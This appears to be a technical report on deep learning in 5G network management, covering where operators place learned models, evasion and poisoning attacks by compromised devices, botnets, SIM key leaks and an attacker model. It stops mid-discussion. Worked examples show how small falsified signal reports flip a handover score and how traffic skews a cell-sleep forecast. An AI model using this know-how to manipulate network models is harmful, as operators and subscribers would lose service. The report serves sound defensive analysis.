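# Deep learning in 5G network management: attacks through compromised devices and assurance before deployment

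## How a 5G network is managed and where learned models fit

A 5G (fifth-generation) mobile network consists of radio sites, central computers and management software that connect phones and other equipment to the internet and to each other. Running one involves a very large number of small decisions, such as which phone transmits next, at what power and through which cell, and which radio sites can switch off at night. Engineers have traditionally written fixed rules for these decisions. Mobile operators now use learned models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from data, for some of them. Much of the recent work uses deep learning, the branch of machine learning based on neural networks with many layers.

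Much of that data comes from devices, meaning any phone, router, sensor or appliance that connects to the network with a subscription. The standards call these user equipment (UE). The operator does not own most devices and cannot inspect what runs on them, so anyone who takes control of one also controls some of the data the models receive. How much this matters depends on where in the network a model sits, what data it takes in and what it can change.

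### One phone, from the radio link to the management layer

Suppose a passenger on a train starts a video. Her phone measures the signal from its base station (called the gNB in the standards) and sends back a channel quality indicator (CQI), a number from 0 to 15 that rates how well it receives the signal. It also reports how much data it has waiting to send and how strong the neighbouring cells are. The base station uses the CQI to choose how densely to pack bits into the signal. If the CQI is too high, the phone fails to decode the data and the base station has to send it again, while a CQI that is too low wastes capacity.

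The scheduler uses the same reports. It is the software in the base station that divides the available frequencies into resource blocks and assigns them to devices. It repeats this in every slot, which lasts a millisecond or less, so it has no time to consult a machine elsewhere. Handover, the transfer of a moving phone to another cell, takes milliseconds to seconds. The base stations and the equipment that controls them make up the radio access network (RAN).

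Her traffic then passes to the core network. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (Jeon and Pack, 2023) describes the core as a set of separate functions that offer services to one another. One authenticates the phone, another registers it and follows it as it moves, a third opens its data session and manages its internet address, and a fourth supplies the policy rules for its traffic. The user plane function forwards the packets, reports usage and applies the right quality level. Most of this happens in response to events, such as a phone attaching or opening a new session.

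Operators can also reserve a share of network resources for one type of service or one customer, such as the cranes in a port. That share is called a network slice, and it may come with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract that fixes the quality the operator must deliver and the penalty for missing it. The fractions of radio capacity given to the slices add up to one, so giving more to one slice leaves less for the others. The standards define slicing, but *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (Romero and Suyama, 2025) reports that operators did not yet use it widely as of 2025. Romero and Suyama also found only one study that had tried to implement the standard's analysis of slice load.

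The management layer sits above all this. It gathers counters, alarms and configuration records from every site and plans changes over minutes, hours or weeks. The passenger's video appears in this data only as a small part of a traffic counter, so one device will rarely change a decision at this level, though a large group might.

### Where an operator can put a model

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the mobile standards, defined a core network component called the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) to collect data and supply statistics and predictions to other functions. 3GPP's *Reference Architecture for Data Analytics* lists NWDAF's data sources, which include the functions that handle registration, sessions, policy and subscriptions, as well as outside applications and the management system. One part of NWDAF trains models and another runs them. Other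 core functions either request an answer or subscribe to regular updates. Training can run offline, but Jeon and Pack note that some queries need a reply within tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Romero and Suyama count one use case in Release 15 of the standard and 23 in Release 19. The list now covers device movement, abnormal device behaviour, congestion caused by user data and predicted storms of signalling messages. The version that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published in May 2024 also lists services for training, distributing and monitoring models. Research implementations cover less than the standard. None of the most widely used open-source 5G cores had added NWDAF to its official code when Romero and Suyama wrote, so academic groups tend to run tests on prototypes they built themselves.

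NWDAF passes its predictions to another function that steers traffic, and the damage from a wrong prediction depends on how that function responds. In Jeon and Pack's example, NWDAF predicts that a device's throughput will fall. The policy function responds by raising the device's quality level, and the user plane function may reserve more resources for the device, which it would not need if the prediction were wrong.

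In the radio network, the options depend on how open the equipment is. Conventional base stations usually run their optimisation algorithms inside the vendor's software. The operator sets targets but has little control over how the equipment meets them (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, 2026). Open RAN (O-RAN) is a design with open interfaces that lets different vendors supply equipment and control software. Five large operators launched the alliance behind it in 2018. O-RAN's distinctive part is the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control applications, including those of third parties.

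O-RAN has two such controllers. The non-real-time RIC belongs to the management layer and hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC exchanges measurements and commands with the base stations and hosts xApps. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) gives typical execution times of one second or more for the non-real-time loop and on the order of 10 milliseconds or more for the near-real-time loop. Loops inside the base station, such as radio scheduling, can run below 10 milliseconds. According to the specification, the slow loop must be significantly slower than the fast one for any given task to keep the result stable. Otherwise, each loop reacts to corrections the other has not finished making.

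Traffic steering shows how the controllers divide the work. An rApp examines performance trends across many cells and writes a load-balancing policy. An xApp applies that policy to current radio measurements and picks the cell that will take over the passenger's phone. Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe a similar division for energy saving. The rApp sets a limit on how far a large antenna array can shrink while service stays acceptable, and the xApp selects a configuration within that limit. Researchers have proposed a third kind of application, the dApp, which would run inside the base station and make decisions in less than 10 milliseconds. O-RAN specifications do not yet include dApps as a formal tier, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

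These controllers receive little raw data from devices. Base stations turn signals and reports into performance measurements, which xApps mostly use, while rApps draw on network-wide and historical data (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *From Telemetry to Intelligence*). Aggregation reduces the effect of a single false report and hides which device sent it.

Models can also be trained in one part of the network and used in another. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes management-layer analytics that supply trained models to NWDAF and, for coverage optimisation, to base stations. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) outlines a comparable route in O-RAN, where the non-real-time side trains models and sends validated ones to the near-real-time RIC. Bad training data collected in one place can therefore affect decisions somewhere else.

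### Three kinds of learning, and when a rule is better

Supervised learning fits a model to examples for which the right answer is known. Jeon and Pack trained such a model to predict a device's throughput from its identity, its location, the state of the radio network, the signal strength and past throughput. The examples came from measurements in real 5G networks, which included the throughput that followed. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. Its mean squared error was 0.14 with all five inputs and 0.29 without location and radio-network state. This improvement gives designers a strong reason to include the extra inputs, even though a device may be able to influence some of them.

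Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data, and operators can use it to find behaviour that does not resemble the rest. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network trained to compress normal records and rebuild them; a record that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. Romero and Suyama examined 23 NWDAF studies and found autoencoders in one and clustering of core signalling traffic in another. Unsupervised learning suits the detection of abnormal device behaviour because nobody has a complete set of labelled examples of it. Its weakness is that unusual behaviour may be harmless, such as the traffic when a crowd leaves a stadium after a match.

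Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward. At each step the controller receives a description of the network (the state), chooses an action and gets a score (the reward). For putting cells to sleep, the state might be the traffic load, the action "sleep" or "stay awake", and the reward the energy saved minus a penalty for poor service. Training looks for the policy, meaning the mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected value of

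r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method takes delayed effects into account. A cell that sleeps now sends its users to neighbouring cells, which may be overloaded ten minutes later. It also needs no list of correct actions, which would be expensive to produce. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, call it the preferred method in O-RAN, where its main attraction is that it can adapt resource allocation to changing load and interference.

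Lu and colleagues concede that conventional optimisation and rules still work well under well-defined conditions. They argue for learning because rules become hard to design and maintain when traffic, objectives and limits keep changing. Forecasting is the clearest example, since an operator with thousands of cells cannot write a daily traffic pattern for each one by hand. A learned model could only add errors to authentication, because a device either proves that it holds the right key or does not.

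Hard limits are especially awkward for reinforcement learning. A designer can put an SLA into the reward as a penalty, but must then choose its weight, and if the weight is too small the controller learns to save electricity at the expense of service. The alternative is to state the limit separately, as a constraint on the expected total of some cost. Lu and colleagues point out that a common family of methods for this guarantees the limit only on average and only once training has converged, so a policy can meet that standard and still break the contract on a particular night. Trial and error on paying customers is also undesirable, so researchers usually train in simulators, and the resulting policy may perform worse in a physical network.

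Some designs combine the two. In xDiff, a system described by Lu and colleagues, a learned xApp gives each combination of base-station unit, device and resource block a preference between −1 and 1. A modified version of proportional-fair scheduling, a conventional rule, then assigns the resource blocks. The basic rule ranks devices by the rate each could achieve now divided by the rate it has recently received. The achievable rate depends on the CQI, so a false CQI can distort the fixed rule's ranking too. But an engineer can work out on paper how far a false report will shift that rule's result, which is much harder to do for a deep network.

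### Ten functions that use learned models

The table lists ten management functions, some of which run in commercial networks and others only in research. The methods, timescales and core inputs for power allocation, scheduling, slicing, traffic steering and cell sleep follow Lu and colleagues. The other rows describe common designs. The fourth column is based on where each measurement originates, and an entry there marks a possible route for an attacker, not a demonstrated attack.

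| Function | Usual model type | Main inputs | What a device produces or can influence | Timescale | What a wrong output does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQI prediction | Supervised, often recurrent | Recent CQI reports, device speed | The CQI reports | Milliseconds | Causes failed transmissions or wastes capacity |
| Power allocation | Reinforcement | Signal quality, CQI, interference | CQI, signal reports, its own transmissions | Milliseconds to seconds | Weakens some links, adds interference to others |
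| Scheduling | Reinforcement, sometimes guiding a fixed rule | CQI, queue lengths, buffer status | CQI, buffer reports, traffic demand | Milliseconds | Gives blocks to devices that cannot use them while others wait |
| Slicing | Hierarchical reinforcement | Load and quality per slice, SLA status | Traffic demand and measured quality within its slice | Minutes to hours | Breaches an SLA or leaves reserved capacity idle |
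| Traffic steering | Reinforcement | Cell load, distribution of devices, signal strength | Signal reports, traffic demand, position | Seconds to minutes | Overloads one cell beside an idle one; triggers needless handovers |
| Mobility prediction | Supervised, often recurrent | Past cells, location, signal strength | Movement, signal reports | Seconds to minutes | Prepares the wrong cell; delays or drops connections |
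| Traffic forecasting | Supervised, on time series | Past traffic counters, time and date | The traffic it generates | Minutes to days | Puts capacity in the wrong place; misleads functions that use the forecast |
| Cell sleep | Reinforcement, or a forecast with a threshold | Current and expected load | Traffic, number of active connections | Minutes to hours | Leaves users with poor service, or wastes energy |
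| Anomaly detection | Unsupervised | Signalling records, traffic statistics | Its own signalling and traffic | Seconds to minutes | Misses an attack, or blocks legitimate devices |
| Fault diagnosis | Large language model | Alarms, logs, fault tickets, configuration, manuals | Connection failures that create alarms and log entries | Minutes to hours | Sends engineers after the wrong cause, or makes a harmful change if it has that authority |

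The fourth column mixes two kinds of influence. A device reports its own CQI, so malicious software on the device can report a false value. The network counts traffic volume itself, so an attacker has to send or request real data to change it. Errors can also pass from one row to another. For example, a bad traffic forecast may put a cell to sleep at the wrong hour even if the sleep controller works as designed.

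### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Evasion means manipulating a model's input while the model is in use, so that its output serves the attacker. Poisoning means putting manipulated data into a model's training set, either for the initial training or when the operator retrains the model. *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity* (Pirbhulal, Abie and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes attacks on the training phase from attacks that come afterwards.

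Evasion can take very little. Suppose a model decides on handovers from three inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the signal strength of the current cell (x₁), the signal strength of a neighbouring cell (x₂) and the load on the current cell (x₃). It computes

s = −4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.2

and orders a handover when s is above zero. A phone measures x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.50, and the base station measures x₃ = 0.50. The score is −2.4 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the phone stays where it is. Now let the phone report 0.58 and 0.52 instead. The score becomes −2.32 + 1.56 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.04, and the phone moves. Two changes of 0.02, which could pass for measurement noise, reversed the decision.

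If an attacker can change each reported input by at most ε, the score of a model of this form can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those inputs, which here is 0.02 × (4 + 3) = 0.14. The sum excludes the weight on load because the phone does not report it. Each additional input the attacker can alter adds to the sum, so a smaller change in each is enough. A phone with a score of −1 would have to alter both reports by about 0.14 to bring its score to zero, and a change that large is much harder to pass off as noise. In a deep network, the slope of the output with respect to each input takes the place of the weight. The slope varies from point to point, and attack programs usually recalculate it as they go.

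That calculation assumed that the attacker knew the weights. An attacker with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs, and would have to send varied signal reports, see which ones led to a handover and infer which changes to the reports affect the decision. Real attackers often fall between the two, since they can read the public standards and perhaps buy the same equipment, but do not have the trained weights. An attacker who controls devices but has no access inside the network may not be able to observe the outputs directly. White-box tests are still useful to an operator because they show what a well-informed attacker could do, though they give little indication of how likely an attacker is to learn that much about the model.

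Poisoning works more slowly. For example, a network might forecast a cell's load at 3 a.m. by averaging the load at that hour on the last four Tuesdays, and let the cell sleep if the forecast is below 15 per cent. Loads of 10, 12, 11 and 11 per cent give a forecast of 11, so the cell sleeps. If an attacker's devices download enough data on two of those nights to push the load to 30 per cent, the forecast rises to 20.5 and the cell stays on, even on a night when the attacker does nothing. Lowering the forecast is harder, because the attacker's devices can withhold their own traffic but not anyone else's. NWDAF collects data continuously and can update its models periodically, as Jeon and Pack describe, so an attacker who misses one round of training may get another chance in the next.

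## What has been observed in live networks

Attacks like those just described need a learned function with some influence over a working network and an attacker who controls equipment connected to that network. Both exist. Operators and their suppliers publish a good deal about the learned functions, as do police, security firms and network engineers about hijacked equipment, but the two groups rarely discuss each other's subject.

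### What operators run

Operators report large savings in fault handling. China Mobile credits its automated operations centres with cutting back-office maintenance staffing by more than 30 per cent and the time to repair faults and settle customer complaints by an average of 30 per cent. These are the company's own figures, from a March 2026 report by the industry association TM Forum that Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) summarises. They don't separate the effect of learned models from that of ordinary scripts. In a trial of AI-driven predictive operations in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel reported 12.6 per cent less lost wireless traffic and a 6 per cent improvement in repair time.

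Some radio optimisation software already acts without waiting for approval. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments in January 2026, when a winter storm cut power to more than a million customers in the United States. Adjusting an antenna changes the area a cell covers and therefore which devices connect to it. The number of adjustments does not show how many customers would have lost service without them. Fierce Network gives potential energy savings as one reason to start automation in the radio network, but the results it lists include no measured electricity savings.

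Verizon's example involves fixed wireless access, which is home broadband delivered through a router with a mobile subscription. The company wrote its own rApp to remove manual work from the handover of these connections between radio generations, and ran it in a live network on an initial installation of Ericsson's controller. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon plans to install the controller nationwide before the end of 2026 and to test further rApps on it. Either fixed rules or a learned model could remove this manual work, and it is unclear from the announcement which one Verizon's rApp uses.

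The most detailed public description of a system that acts alone comes from Australia, where NBN Co, the national broadband company, and Ericsson use an AI agent to manage atmospheric ducting. This weather condition bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) reports that the agent turns a stated goal into tasks, monitors performance, predicts degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, which it can also roll back. No person takes part in the standard flow. The account comes from Ericsson, which sells the system, but TM Forum validated it in June 2026.

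Agents of this kind remain rare. TM Forum found that about 32 per cent of operators have introduced generative AI into network operations in some form, including tools that only answer engineers' questions. The trade publication TelecomTV profiled 56 operators for an index of AI adoption and found that 20 were concentrating on new revenue (Pearce, 2026, *New report highlights telco focus on AI-native revenue opportunities*). It found so few genuinely agentic systems in production that it held a panel discussion on the reasons. Introducing the discussion in *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*, Pearce (2026) attributes the shortage partly to a gap between announcements and deployment.

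Several recent announcements are about future plans. Vodafone Germany said in November 2026 that AI "will analyse network disruptions and develop solutions", according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026). The statement was part of a plan to cut about 2,300 jobs over two financial years. Saudi Arabia's STC Group has set a 2030 target for autonomous operations, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026). In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of Orange describes a slower route in which software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries and eventually coordinates work across the whole network. The operator has to establish trust at each step before taking the next. At the recommending stage, an attacker who misleads the model still needs an engineer to accept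 its recommendation.

### What an autonomy level measures

Operators usually report their progress on a TM Forum scale from 0 (manual operation) to 5 (full autonomy). The scale covers five activities: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At Level 4 the system does the first four by itself and shares goal-setting with people, while at Level 5 it sets its own goals in every situation.

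A Level 4 validation from TM Forum applies to one job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. NBN Co earned its validation for assuring a single service in its fixed wireless network. An operator with two such validations can still be at Level 2 or 3 overall. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Most operators were between Levels 2 and 3 across all their operations.

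The figures for whole companies are unreliable. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent placed their company at Level 3 or above, compared with 19 per cent a year earlier. That difference amounts to two or three people, so it is not evidence of a trend. A study by the consultancy Accenture put 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's results unless the two measured different things.

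One problem is that operators assess themselves. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes TM Forum's evaluation tool as a self-assessment that 45 operators have used since 2024. Bain works with TM Forum on the tool, so it has reason to speak well of it. TM Forum concluded that its criteria were too subjective and too general, and is revising them. Executives of the automation vendor Blue Planet told Fierce Network at a London conference that operators claimed more in public than they admitted in private (*How automated are operator networks today*, 2026). Blue Planet sells software to close that gap, so its executives are not neutral either, but their remark agrees with TM Forum's doubts.

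For security purposes, a function's autonomy level mainly indicates who makes the decision. It does not show whether the function uses a learned model or which of its inputs a device can influence. People mostly review only exceptions. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. A manipulated input that produces an ordinary-looking handover or power change would not count as an exception, so the reviewer would never see it.

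### Botnets of household equipment

A botnet is a large group of hijacked machines controlled by the same people. Its operators typically earn money by selling distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic, and by renting out the machines as residential proxies, which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home.

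The Aisuru botnet set several records for DDoS attacks in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, put it at about 300,000 machines in October, mostly home routers, security cameras and video recorders with outdated software or factory passwords. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) put it at about 500,000 that December and reported a peak attack size of 29.7 terabits per second. Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, also found that telecommunications companies were the most frequent target. Aisuru grew partly through known software flaws and partly, it seems, through a compromised update server at the router maker Totolink.

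A related botnet called Kimwolf spread mainly through cheap Android TV boxes. Many of these boxes ship with a maintenance port open, and attackers reached it by renting proxies already running in the same homes. The security firm Synthient found the port open without a password on at least 67 per cent of infected machines, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*.

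In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. Together the four had infected more than three million machines, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) links them to a fifth botnet, Cecilio, which the operation did not target. Takedowns seldom last. When American authorities dismantled the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025, rival operators took over its machines, and Roland Dobbins of the security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that a cleaned machine is generally reinfected within minutes of going back online.

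New cases kept appearing after the March operation. *4 Тбит/с через домашний Wi-Fi* (Antipov, 2026) describes Dysphoria, which takes over ageing home routers. *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the x.cpe botnet, whose backdoor Google traced to the TV-box manufacturer Videostrong. *Botnet snares 41K SA TVs* (Redelinghuys, 2026) counts about 41,000 of the botnet's boxes in South Africa. *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the sale of household bandwidth. DDoS attacks also continued. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 38 per cent more than in its comparison period (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%*, 2026).

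| Botnet | Main equipment | Estimated size | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | Uncertified Android TV boxes, tablets and projectors | More than 10 million | Google's lawsuit of July 2025 |
| Kimwolf | Android TV boxes | 1.8 million to just over 2 million | The security firm XLab, cited by Nokia; Cybersecurity Help |
| x.cpe | Android TV boxes | More than 1.3 million | The Hacker News |
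| Aisuru | Routers, cameras, video recorders | 300,000 to 500,000 | KrebsOnSecurity; Cloudflare |
| Dysphoria | Routers, gateways, cameras | About 296,000 | Antipov |
| GreedyRat | Android TV boxes | More than 100,000 active per day | The Hacker News |

The rows should not be added together, because one box can belong to several botnets and a daily count is not comparable with a total. Estimates also depend on how researchers convert the number of internet addresses into a number of machines. Cybersecurity Help reports about 12 million addresses a week for some 2 million Kimwolf machines, so counting each address as a machine would overstate the botnet's size about sixfold.

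Most of these machines have no mobile subscription. A TV box joins the home Wi-Fi, and if the home uses fixed wireless, only the router connects to the mobile network. Malware on the box can create traffic, but the router's modem still measures the radio signal and produces the CQI reports. Some botnets also include phones, which do have subscriptions. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes software that turns a phone into a residential proxy, often without the owner's meaningful consent. This software lets a criminal use the phone's connection, but that is far less than control over its radio reports.

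### Damage to the networks that carry the traffic

Infected equipment can harm the network it sits on as well as the attack's target. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, reports that outbound floods of more than 1 terabit per second significantly disrupted both wired and wireless broadband networks. Floods of more than 4 billion packets per second put line cards, the modules that hold a large router's connections, out of service, which also cut off customers uninvolved in the attack. He acknowledges that some operators may not have fully followed recommended practice for protecting that equipment. Netscout sells the defences he recommends, so his account is best read alongside others.

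Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian internet provider Global Secure Layer, logged the sources of an Aisuru attack on 8 October 2025 and gave the data to KrebsOnSecurity. Eleven of the 20 largest sources were American internet providers. AT&T's customers contributed the most, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. Ferguson said the floods had begun to degrade service for uninfected customers of the same providers, and that his company had seen 500 gigabits of attack traffic through Comcast alone. Comcast replied that its network was "not experiencing impacts" and could handle the traffic. Both statements can be true, because a network with spare capacity overall may still have congested links to particular services. The backbone operator Arelion also saw Aisuru attacks that often exceeded 1 terabit per second, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

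Labovitz (2025), in *Botnets, Proxies, and the New Era of Hyper-Scale Attacks*, a presentation for Nokia's network-security business, assumes that each infected machine uploads at an average of 100 megabits per second. At that rate, only 10,000 machines would produce a terabit per second. A fixed-wireless customer usually has much less upload capacity and shares it with everyone else in the cell, so the radio link would fill up before the provider's backbone did. Dobbins warns that on mobile networks, floods and the spread of infection between customers can exhaust the available spectrum and overload the parts of the core network that keep a record of every connection. He describes this as a possibility and doesn't name a mobile operator where it has happened.

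Small providers describe the same trouble from the customer's side. In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, Smith (2026) asked other network engineers on a mailing list how to stop Kimwolf traffic. Benjamin Hatton replied that customers complained about slow internet while a streaming box took up their whole connection and moved terabytes a day, and that they did not believe him when he told them the cause. Jon Lewis of Blue Stream Fiber had traced an infection past the customer's router to a single device, but could learn only the name of its manufacturer, an unfamiliar Chinese company. He considered cleaning up customers' equipment a "non-starter". These accounts are anecdotal, but they come from people who had no product to sell in the discussion.

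### How many infected machines connect by radio

Nobody has published a reliable count of infected machines on mobile or fixed-wireless connections. Labovitz reports more than 100 million infected endpoints on fixed lines with conventional (IPv4) addresses, and about 200 million proxy endpoints in total. The difference is not the mobile share, because it can include fixed lines with newer (IPv6) addresses, and because he estimates the exploitable total at 100 to 200 million. Ferguson's logs sort traffic by provider. T-Mobile's home broadband mostly runs over its mobile network, so much of its share of the traffic probably crossed a radio link. AT&T and Verizon also have large fibre businesses, and their company-wide totals don't separate fibre from wireless traffic.

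Outside researchers also struggle to count infected devices because mobile operators commonly place many customers behind one shared internet address (carrier-grade network address translation). A thousand infected phones may then look like a handful of machines. Frequent address changes cause the opposite error, as they did with Kimwolf, by making one device look like several. Operators could produce the missing count for their own networks. Aisuru cannot forge the source of its traffic, Dobbins notes, and equipment in the mobile core can match a flow to the subscriber identity on the SIM.

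### Stolen SIM keys

Unlike a botnet, leaked SIM credentials let an attacker authenticate to the network without compromising any devices. Each SIM holds a secret key, and the operator keeps a copy. When a device connects, the network sends it a random number. The SIM computes an answer from that number and the key, and the network checks the answer against its own calculation, so anyone who holds the key can answer correctly.

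SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered in April 2025 that intruders had copied data from the servers that hold its subscribers' authentication keys. In July, a government-led investigation concluded that the stolen records covered about 27 million subscriber identities and included the keys. With an identity, its key and the operator's settings for the authentication calculation, a criminal could program a blank SIM and connect as that customer. A criminal who also recorded the customer's radio traffic could work out its encryption keys. SK Telecom offered its customers replacement SIMs, which carry new keys and make the stolen keys useless, and strengthened its checks for cloned SIMs.

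The stolen keys did not give anyone control of the customers' phones. An attacker who wanted to send false signal reports would still need a modem for each connection and a way to alter what it reports, and a prepaid SIM from a shop would work just as well. The leak would help an attacker add more connections and disguise them, since cloned subscriptions come with years of normal history and a model for detecting abnormal behaviour might be less likely to flag them. But a clone would compete with the real phone for the same registration, and customers notice when their phone stops working. Orange Belgium's breach in August 2025 was less serious in this respect. It exposed SIM card numbers and unlocking codes for 850,000 customer accounts, which can help a fraudster take over a phone number but are not enough to clone a SIM.

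### Why there may be no known case

No operator, supplier or authority appears to have publicly reported anyone using devices to mislead a learned function in a live mobile network. All published demonstrations are experiments. The closest case is in fixed wireless, where Verizon uses an rApp to automate handovers and some customers' equipment took part in the Aisuru botnet's attacks. Nothing suggests that the botnet affected the rApp.

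Operators might well not notice an attack of this kind, because a misled model makes the same kinds of decision as one working normally, such as keeping a cell awake, moving a phone to a neighbouring cell or giving a slice slightly more capacity than it needs. To recognise manipulation, an engineer would have to know what the model would have decided with genuine data, which requires stored copies of the inputs and the model version in use at the time. Cells also perform badly for many ordinary reasons, including weather, crowds and faulty hardware, and an engineer will usually check those first.

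Cloudflare found that floods from the Aisuru botnet held their peak for only 30 to 70 seconds. The cell in the earlier poisoning example sleeps at 3 a.m. if its forecast load is below 15 per cent. If a one-minute flood fills that cell during an hour when its load is otherwise 11 per cent, the hour's average rises to about 12.5 per cent and the four-week forecast rises from 11 to about 11.4 per cent. The forecast is still below the threshold, so the cell sleeps as usual and nobody has a reason to investigate.

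Proxy traffic is less dramatic but could matter more. A terabyte a day in one direction, spread evenly, is about 93 megabits per second. In a cell that can carry 1 gigabit per second, that adds about 9 percentage points to the load. After four weeks the forecast load would be 20 per cent, and the cell would stay on. The forecast would be correct, because the traffic is real and will probably continue. It would become wrong only when the traffic stopped, for instance after a police operation. The cell would then stay on for a few weeks with little traffic, wasting electricity even though nobody had intended to deceive the operator's model.

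Operators that did notice an attack would have little reason to disclose it. A public account would show other attackers what works, could start a dispute with the vendor over who was at fault, and might give a business customer grounds to claim a penalty under its SLA. It would also fit poorly with announcements of rising autonomy levels. A few hours of poor handovers are unlikely to cause an outage or expose personal data, so people outside the company might never hear of the attack.

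It is also quite possible that no such attack has happened. Criminals already earn money from floods and proxies, and botnet operators who disturb the network their bots depend on risk losing them. Extortion or sabotage by a state would be a more plausible motive. So far, few learned functions act without human approval, which limits what such attacks could achieve. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the functions are safe, because attackers have had little reason to try and network operators have had few means of detecting an attack.

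## What a compromised device can make a model see

Nobody has reported an attack on a learned function in a live network, so researchers have had to reason from what a device can and cannot do. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues gave the most precise account in *Wild Networks* (2022). Their attacker controls devices with valid subscriptions but has no access inside the network. They call her "myopic" because she can't see beyond her own devices, though "device-only attacker" is a plainer name.

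### The device-only attacker

The attacker wants to harm the operator by misleading a model that some network function relies on. She can change anything about how her devices behave, from the way she uses an app to the modem's firmware, but she cannot alter the data once the network has received it. She has seen neither the model nor its training data, though technical reports and research papers give her a rough idea of some of its inputs. She therefore has to guess, choosing a change in behaviour that should affect an input she believes the model uses.

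Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even the usual black-box test relies on the unstated assumption that the attacker has broken into the mobile network, because the outputs of its models may be visible only from inside.

Let x be the raw data that a device would normally produce, Fₓ the input features that the network computes from it, M the model and e the change in the device's behaviour. The attack succeeds if

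M(Fₓ₊ₑ) ≠ M(Fₓ)

The altered behaviour makes the model give a different output than it would for normal behaviour, although the right answer has not changed. Some published attacks add the change e directly to the features, as M(Fₓ + e), which amounts to editing numbers inside the 5G network. An attacker who controls only devices has to change their behaviour instead and accept whatever features the network computes from it.

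For this reason the paper separates four sets of features: those the model uses, those the attacker knows about, those she can deliberately alter, and those that actually change. Suppose a handover model uses a phone's CQI, the signal strength of a neighbouring cell, the load on the current cell and the phone's recent throughput. The attacker knows about the first three. She can deliberately alter only the CQI and the neighbour's signal strength, because her phone reports them. But when her phone reports a lower CQI, the base station sends data more slowly, so the throughput falls too, even though she didn't know the model used it. This side effect may strengthen her attack or cancel it.

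The attacker also has trouble finding out whether her false report worked. The model's output, M, goes to a network function, N, which combines it with other inputs, I, that do not depend on her device, such as other users' demand. Apruzzese and colleagues write the result as N(M+I), where the plus sign means "together with". If the model's output favours a handover but the neighbouring cell is full, the function may keep the phone on its current cell, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that her report failed.

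This obstacle is only partial, because a phone knows which cell serves it and how fast its data arrives. Suppose the other inputs vary so much that the network moves a phone that reports honestly to another cell in 40 per cent of attempts, and a false report raises that to 50 per cent. An attacker would need roughly 390 honest and 390 false attempts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Making that many attempts would be tedious with one phone but easy with thousands, so the assumption that the attacker learns nothing useful from the network's response fits an individual better than someone who controls a botnet.

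### False reports from genuine subscribers

The most direct way to mislead a model is to send it false data. Whoever controls a phone's modem can falsify its CQI and signal-strength reports. Position is easier to fake, because software on the phone can replace the coordinates from the satellite receiver.

Most criminals would find it hard to control a phone's modem, because it runs its own firmware, separate from the phone's operating system. An ordinary malicious app usually cannot change what the modem reports. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that an attacker needs to defeat a phone's protections only once for each brand. That helps someone who has many identical phones, but it is much less help to a botnet operator, who would have to reach the modems of thousands of strangers remotely. An attacker with a valid SIM can avoid the problem by using a software-defined radio, a general-purpose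 transmitter controlled by a computer.

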